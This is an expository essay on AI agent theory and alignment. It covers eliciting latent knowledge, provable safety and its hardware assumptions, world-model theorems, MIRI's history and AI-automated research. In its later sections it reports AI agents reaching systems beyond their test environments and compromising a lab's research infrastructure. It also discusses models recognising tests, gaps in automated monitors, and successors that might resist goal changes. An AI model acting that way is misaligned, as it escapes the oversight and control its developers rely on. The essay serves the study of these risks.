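This test gives moderately encouraging results for a diamond. Almost any chip is enough to determine the gem's crystal structure, and given that structure and the temperature, the vibrations in distant chips are nearly independent. The kind of material should therefore translate between models. The amount fails the test because one chip is not enough to determine the gem's size, so the machine's score would have to be rebuilt from many local facts about what is where.

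Wentworth and Lorell say that natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree on the predictions for the observations in question, although they may disagree about others. It shows that a translation exists but not how to find it, and the translation could be too long for anyone to use.

If the machine's model does contain the diamond, another approach is to train the machine to answer questions about it. Paul Christiano and colleagues named the problem of doing this "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021. In their main example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault, and a thief might leave a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The machine's model may include the fact that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the camera can't tell.

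Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on this approach in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, which show how the variables in an environment affect one another, what an agent can see and what it gets rewarded for. In their example, a machine reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Its developers have measurements of temperature, rain and wind but none of sunshine, so their feedback can depend on sunshine only through what they infer from those measurements.

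Suppose the developers' inferences are correct throughout training. A machine that reports its own belief about the sunshine then gives the same answers as one that predicts what the developers would conclude. Later, someone installs a heater beside the thermometer. On a cloudy day, the first machine answers "cloudy", but the second answers "sunny" because the developers would infer sunshine from the reading. No feedback during training could have distinguished the two. Friedl and colleagues prove that a feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the machine's behaviour cannot guarantee the honest machine, even if the feedback during training is perfect.

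The words "certain" and "behaviour" limit the result. The theorem does not give the probability of getting the dishonest machine, which might be small if honest answers are easier to learn. It also does not rule out methods that examine the machine's internal workings, but those methods have to find the variable for sunshine inside the model, which is again the problem of ontology identification.

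*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the theory. Its list of recent results includes condensation, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat.

### Proofs and the hardware beneath them

People often want a machine to stay within limits as well as pursue a goal, and a limit stated in mathematics also has to refer to something physical. Proofs about software are the most developed case. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in seL4 do exactly what a formal specification requires. seL4 is a kernel, the core program that controls every other program's access to a computer's memory and processor. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and never performs an unsafe operation.

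Klein and colleagues stated those assumptions. The compiler had to translate the C code correctly, about 600 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine had to be correct, and the hardware had to work as its manual describes. Later work removed some of these assumptions. In 2013 Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The assumption about hardware is harder to remove. Engineers can prove that a chip's design matches its manual, but they still have to assume that the finished chip matches its design.

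Memory chips show how this assumption can fail. A chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the chip refreshes it many times a second. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues reported that repeatedly opening one row of memory cells can drain the charge in neighbouring rows before the next refresh, flipping bits there without any program writing to them. They found such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, in some cases after only 139,000 openings. The following year, researchers at Google used the effect to let an ordinary program take control of a whole computer.

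A proof about a kernel remains true when this happens, but it applies to a machine whose memory keeps what programs write to it. We can cover the real machine by adding the disturbance to the model. Kim and colleagues proposed, as one remedy, refreshing a neighbouring row after a small, randomly chosen fraction of openings. Suppose each opening has a 1 in 2,000 chance of refreshing the threatened row. The chance that 139,000 consecutive openings all fail to refresh it is about 6 × 10⁻³¹, which is as good as a proof for practical purposes.

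However, this figure depends on a physical quantity that manufacturers change. By 2020, researchers had found newer chips in which 4,800 openings of each of the two rows on either side were enough. With 9,600 openings in total, the chance of missing every refresh is about 0.8%, and an attacker can try again many times a second. The designers could not have learned this from the mathematics alone and had to measure the new chips.

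A search process can also find physical effects that its designers left out. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported using artificial evolution, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far, to search for an electronic circuit that oscillates. They judged each candidate by the output of a real circuit. Soares recounts that one successful circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation.

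The goal was stated in terms of observations, and the search found an easier way to produce the right reading. The example also shows how even a correct proof about a diagram can fail for the physical circuit. If the diagram shows only components and wires, one could correctly prove that such a circuit has no source of oscillation, but the proof would not hold for the real circuit because the diagram leaves out radio waves. This would not require an unusual mistake by the designers, since circuit diagrams routinely treat a wire as only a connection between components.

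### Proving safety against a model of the physical world

One response is to include the physical world in the proof. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that powerful AI should run only if both its software and its hardware provably meet requirements set by people. Finding the proofs may take a very capable AI, but a short, simple program can check them, so nobody has to trust the AI that found them. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this control would hold however intelligent the machine is, because no machine can do what is mathematically impossible.

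David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

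For example, suppose a delivery robot must never hit a person before it has stopped. The world model contains four assumptions: the robot detects anyone within 10 metres, it starts braking within 0.2 seconds, its brakes slow it by at least 3 metres per second every second, and nobody approaches at more than 2 metres per second. At 5.4 metres per second, the robot travels about 5.9 metres before it stops, and a person covers at most 4.0 metres in that time. The total is just under 10 metres, so a speed limit of 5.4 metres per second is provably safe in this model.

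The software engineer Andrew Dickson argues against such plans in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that strong proofs about the physical world are out of reach, and that at best we can get guarantees about rough approximations of it over short periods. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a world model, but not that the model is true. No finite number of observations can show that the model is right everywhere, although they can show that it is wrong. If wet leaves halve the robot's braking power, the same calculation gives about 10.8 metres for the robot and 7.6 for the person, so the proof no longer applies.

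Supporters can answer that a world model does not have to be accurate as long as it is cautious. The robot's model covers every path people could take at up to 2 metres per second, instead of predicting where they will walk. It could allow for wet leaves by assuming weaker brakes, but the robot's speed limit would then have to be lower. Civil engineers build bridges on the same principle. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much they can be trusted, from no explicit model, through models that human experts have checked, to models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics.

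This answer is convincing for the robot, where the danger depends on a few quantities that engineers can measure. It is less convincing for a machine that designs new molecules, because a cautious model of the human body would have to allow for so many possible effects that it would rule out nearly everything. Caution also helps only with quantities that are in the model. Bird and Layzell could have allowed generous margins for every component and still missed the radio. The more widely a machine searches for plans that pass the verifier, the more likely it is to find one that passes because of something the model omits.

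Another safeguard is to monitor the world while the machine runs. If the readings depart from what the model allows, a simpler controller takes over and brings the machine to a safe state. For example, if a sensor detects that the robot is braking too slowly, the system could reduce the robot's top speed from then on. Monitoring catches errors that show up in the readings early enough to act on. It is less effective against a machine that can influence its own sensors, for the same reason that better cameras do not protect the goal of making people smile.

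Another approach is to use many world models at once. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues consider a guard that weighs candidate models by the evidence and looks for plausible ones that predict a high risk of harm from a proposed action. They use those models' predictions to bound the true probability of harm. Nobody has to verify any one model, but the guarantee holds only if the true model is among the candidates, an assumption called realizability.

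Progress since then has been faster on proofs than on world models. The British research agency ARIA set up a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the approach. In 2025 Sergiu Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues tested whether language models could write programs and prove that they meet a given specification. The models succeeded on 82% of problems in Dafny, a programming language designed for such proofs, and on 27% in Lean, a language that mathematicians also use. If this progress continues, verified software on the scale of seL4 should become much cheaper to produce. Using it would remove many of the errors that attackers and badly behaved programs exploit.

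The assumptions about everything outside the software would remain. In 2026, AI agents under test acted on real systems that their testers thought the agents couldn't reach. A proof that a program cannot leave its test environment must start from a description of what that environment connects to, and someone has to check that the description is correct.

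## What the formal models say about AI systems built by training

Engineers built the AI agents that reached past their test environments in 2026 by training neural networks, not by deriving them from an equation for an ideal agent. A neural network is a large collection of adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers little by little until the network does better on examples and tasks. A formal model may still describe such a system. The network may approximate the ideal, as some researchers claim when they compare language models with Solomonoff's predictor. Researchers may also be able to prove what a system must contain from the assumption that it performs well, however it was built.

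### From competence to a model of the world

AIXI plans with explicit models of its environment, but many trained agents have no part that anyone designed as a model. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that they do not need one, because the world is its own best model. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's Good Regulator Theorem of 1970 seems to contradict him, since it is supposed to show that whatever controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues object in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, a controller that minimises the entropy of its environment has a deterministic policy. A controller that takes the same action in every state would count as a "model" in this sense.

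Their own theorem uses a stricter definition. A world model is an estimate of the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, for every combination of the three, with a bounded error. They assume that:

- the environment has finitely many states, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action;
- these probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other;
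- the agent sees the state, has at least two actions, and follows a deterministic policy that takes a goal as well as a history;
- the agent is competent at goals of up to *n* steps, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", including goals that offer alternatives.

Competence means that the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

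In the extraction procedure, the agent chooses between two bets on its own experience. Suppose a door opens with probability 0.7 when a robot pushes it, and we want to recover that number by watching the robot.

1. Give the robot a goal that it can satisfy in either of two ways. It must push the door ten times, returning to the same spot each time, and the door must open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. The robot has to commit itself to one of the two at the start, say by turning left or right.
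2. Repeat this for every *r* from 0 to 10, and note where the robot switches from "more than *r*" to "at most *r*".
3. A perfect agent switches at the median number of openings. For *r* = 6, "more than six" succeeds with probability 0.65. For *r* = 7, "at most seven" succeeds with probability 0.62. The switch at 7 tells us that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74.
4. Do the same for every other state, action and outcome.

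With 100 pushes, the range narrows to about one percentage point. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, since the two bets are almost equally good near the median. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is still limited:

$$|\hat p-p|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}\;p\,(1-p)}$$

Here *p* is the true probability of one outcome of one action in one state, and *p* with a hat is the estimate. If the outcome has probability 0.9 and the agent has δ = 0.1 for goals of up to 101 steps, the error in the estimate is at most about 0.045. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain a model about as accurate, with an error of at most about 0.042, if it achieves that rate for goals of up to 1,001 steps.

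The theorem does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best, but not whether that action works 60% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about these probabilities can be recovered from its policy.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour, using longer records to make them more competent. Every agent failed completely at some goals, however long its record, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* was the length of the longest goals at which the agent's average shortfall stayed within 4%, so the error was about half as large when *n* was four times as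 large. This is encouraging, because real agents also fail completely at some things. But the world was tiny, and it satisfied all the assumptions about environments.

### What the theorem leaves out

The extraction procedure is the same for every agent and every environment, and it starts with no information about the probabilities, so they have to come from the policy. This answers the objection, suggested by Putnam's rock, that the model is in the procedure and not in the agent. However, the theorem does not show that the agent uses a model to plan, because a huge table of correct responses would also pass the test.

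The procedure also needs a list of states for expressing the goals. Goals about the door work for the robot because the experimenter and the robot's policy share the state "door open". To give a machine goals about diamonds, someone would first have to solve the ontology identification problem from the previous section, at least well enough that the machine interprets those goals as intended.

Two of the theorem's assumptions rule out the situations that separate an embedded agent from AIXI. The first is that every state can be reached from every other, so nothing the agent does is irreversible. A robot that drops an anvil on itself, for example, must have some way of returning to its earlier state. The second is that the agent's policy is fixed from outside, as in any model with a Cartesian boundary, so the environment cannot damage the policy. We can therefore use the theorem to infer a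 good deal about what a competent agent knows of its surroundings, but not what it knows of itself.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. For an outcome with a probability of 0.001, the error in the earlier example can be as large as 0.0047, so the agent need not distinguish a disaster that happens one time in a thousand from one that never happens. Richens and colleagues hope that extracted models could supply the world model that plans for provably safe AI require, but the theorem allows the largest errors, relative to the probability itself, for the rare disasters that a safety proof most needs to cover.

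*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), by other researchers, extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act partly at random, and to agents competent at fewer goals. The original theorem assumed a deterministic policy, which would have excluded language models as people normally use them, because they generate text partly at random.

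*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) makes a claim about an agent's memory rather than its policy, and requires good performance only on average. Suppose an agent has to bet on whether a treatment will work, and the chance is 90% after one patient history and 10% after another. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the two histories places the same bet both times, so if they are equally common it wins half its bets when it could have won 90%. To do well, it has to remember the difference. If the chances were 51% and 49%, an agent that forgot the difference would lose only one more bet in a hundred, so the theorem applies to tests with a large gap between the options.

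Adapting to changes in the environment requires more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, which represents which things affect which. An agent can use a barometer to plan for the weather if it knows only how the two are correlated. Once somebody starts moving the needle by hand, the agent also needs to know that the needle does not cause the rain. Agents that rewrite software or build machines constantly make changes of this kind.

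Some of the disagreement over whether trained systems have world models is about what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use it for programs that generate video, for learned simulators and for models that predict observations and actions together. A video generator may produce a convincing video of a falling cup without containing accurate probabilities for what happens when a robot lets go of one.

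### Whether theory has to come first

These theorems start from competence, which engineers can measure, whereas MIRI's researchers started from ideal reasoning because they thought testing alone could not justify trust in a system smarter than its makers. Tests cover the situations that the makers thought of, and a sufficiently capable system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Someone would need to understand why the system reasons well to be confident about its behaviour outside the tests. The researchers therefore asked which parts of the problem they could not solve even with a computer as large as they liked. Two of the answers were the Löbian obstacle and logical uncertainty.

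In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, asked four of its technical advisers and eight outside experts to review three of MIRI's recent papers anonymously before it decided on a grant. Soares (2016) quotes their criticisms and answers them for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

One paper was about getting a theorem prover to trust its own proofs. A reviewer observed that the paper was motivated by programs that update themselves, but that nobody had tried the method on one. Soares agreed, and said the follow-up had been slow because the theorem prover needed work. He added that MIRI wanted to push people who verify software towards tools that could handle systems that change, and did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers.

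Several reviewers doubted that the obstacle mattered. One thought it would probably not affect agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability by the evidence that people use. Another expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic when it helps but do not work by proving theorems. Soares accepted most of the first point, since people more or less trust themselves without running into Löb's theorem. He replied to the second that a heuristic which approximates something unworkable will probably not work well either.

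His reply is weaker than it looks, because a heuristic need not approximate the ideal agent that fails. A program that discounts the future will not put off pressing the button forever, even if nobody designed it to escape a paradox. It is also unsafe to assume that an approximation will work because the ideal does. Tětek and colleagues show that an ideal agent may preserve its goal perfectly while a close approximation ruins it.

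The other two papers presented methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. One reviewer was "not extremely impressed" and objected that methods which list every proof take exponential time. Soares said that neither paper was compelling alone. One method kept the probabilities consistent with logical relations between statements, and the other learned patterns from data. Combining them had led to logical induction, which he expected to be more interesting. He counted any program as progress, even a slow one, because earlier ideals were uncomputable.

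Soares identified two underlying disagreements between MIRI and the advisers. Both sides expected people to build advanced AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, but MIRI thought aligning such a system would be much harder than the advisers did. MIRI was also more optimistic that basic research could change which kind of powerful AI came first. Events have gone against MIRI on the second point, because companies built the leading systems by training ever larger networks, with little help from agent theory. MIRI's first claim remains open, and the argument about tests applies to a trained network at least as well as to a theorem prover.

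Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite its reservations. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, citing a machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction. So in one case, two papers that impressed few people led to a result that outsiders valued.

The programme did not last in that form. MIRI announced in 2018 that it had taken up new lines of research, most of which it would keep private, and at the end of 2020 it said that these had largely failed. In its January 2024 strategy update, it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, though it had not concluded that the theory was unnecessary. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book calling for an international halt to the development of superintelligent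 AI.

Other researchers never accepted that theory should come first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that safety research progresses best in close contact with the systems it studies. The history of the steam engine supports this view, since engines had been pumping out mines for a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the limits on their efficiency in 1824. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability take the same approach when they look inside networks for the parts that represent, say, the squares of a game board. The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives them some grounds for expecting to find such parts, because the policy is computed from the network's internal activity. However, when a poorly understood steam engine exploded and killed the people near it, engineers could still learn from the explosion, whereas MIRI worries that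 the first serious AI failure could leave nobody able to correct it.

Formal agent theory continues on a small scale in 2026, and no single organisation directs it. Hutter and several colleagues work on universal agents at Google DeepMind, where Richens, Everitt and their co-authors proved their theorem. Kim and Lee extended the AIXI family this year. Demski now studies when one agent can trust another, while Wentworth and Lorell study how concepts translate between models. Much of the newer work is about what all competent or predictive systems must have in common, so it could apply to trained systems without researchers first having to describe a better ideal.

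### AI systems that help build their successors

Meanwhile, trusting a successor has become partly a practical problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states that this has not happened. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how far their systems had progressed toward this.

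| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February | an automated "research intern" exists |
| What that means | AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | AI does well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| Scale in August | about 30,000 agents at work at any time on the most-used platform | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday |
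| What people still do | supervise; no measured area is fully autonomous | set priorities, judge results, decide whether to scale, pause or deploy |

Raj reports Anthropic's figures in *AI is now building AI*, and OpenAI reports its own in *Research acceleration* (2026). Both companies rely on a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The list divides the work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each task.

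The figures measure activity better than progress. Three agent-workdays may produce less than a good researcher does in one day. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and warns that the parts of research that are hard to automate will increasingly determine how fast it advances. The companies are also reporting on themselves, partly using their own AI. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude leads.

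In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to let outside evaluators check such figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. According to AP (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. This is better evidence than a company's own account, but outsiders cannot check it fully because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible reading.

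### Assumptions that the practice leaves unexamined

None of these figures shows whether the current model can influence the people and programs that approve the next one. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. In the formal models' terms, the agents' actions had reached the machinery behind the Cartesian boundary. Hardening the infrastructure is probably the right response, but it restores the boundary only against routes that someone has thought of.

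The self-rewriting systems that rely on tests mostly keep the benchmark or the evaluator fixed. At an AI company, the model, the training code and the tests all change, and AI helps to write them. Only human judgement stays in place, and people see a small part of the whole. According to Raj, every action by Anthropic's agents on that platform passes through an automatic monitor, and the monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. About 50 of these reach a person. In August the monitor blocked roughly one decision in 47,000, but that rate doesn't show how many it should have blocked and missed.

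Adding monitors helps less if they resemble one another. Two independent monitors that each miss 1% of harmful actions would together miss one in 10,000, but two copies of one monitor would miss the same 1%. Meulemans and colleagues argue that an agent should expect copies of its own program elsewhere in its world. Anyone who uses one family of models to write code, test it and monitor for harmful actions should likewise expect copies, and not multiply the error rates as if they were independent.

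No one knows whether a trained network asked to help change its successor's goal would welcome the change, ignore it or resist it, as Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic, ignorant and realistic agents, respectively, might. Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests an experiment in which researchers tell the network in some trials that its edits will change what its successor pursues, tell it in others that they will not, and compare the edits. One such result would not settle how a more capable model would behave, because that model might recognise the experiment.
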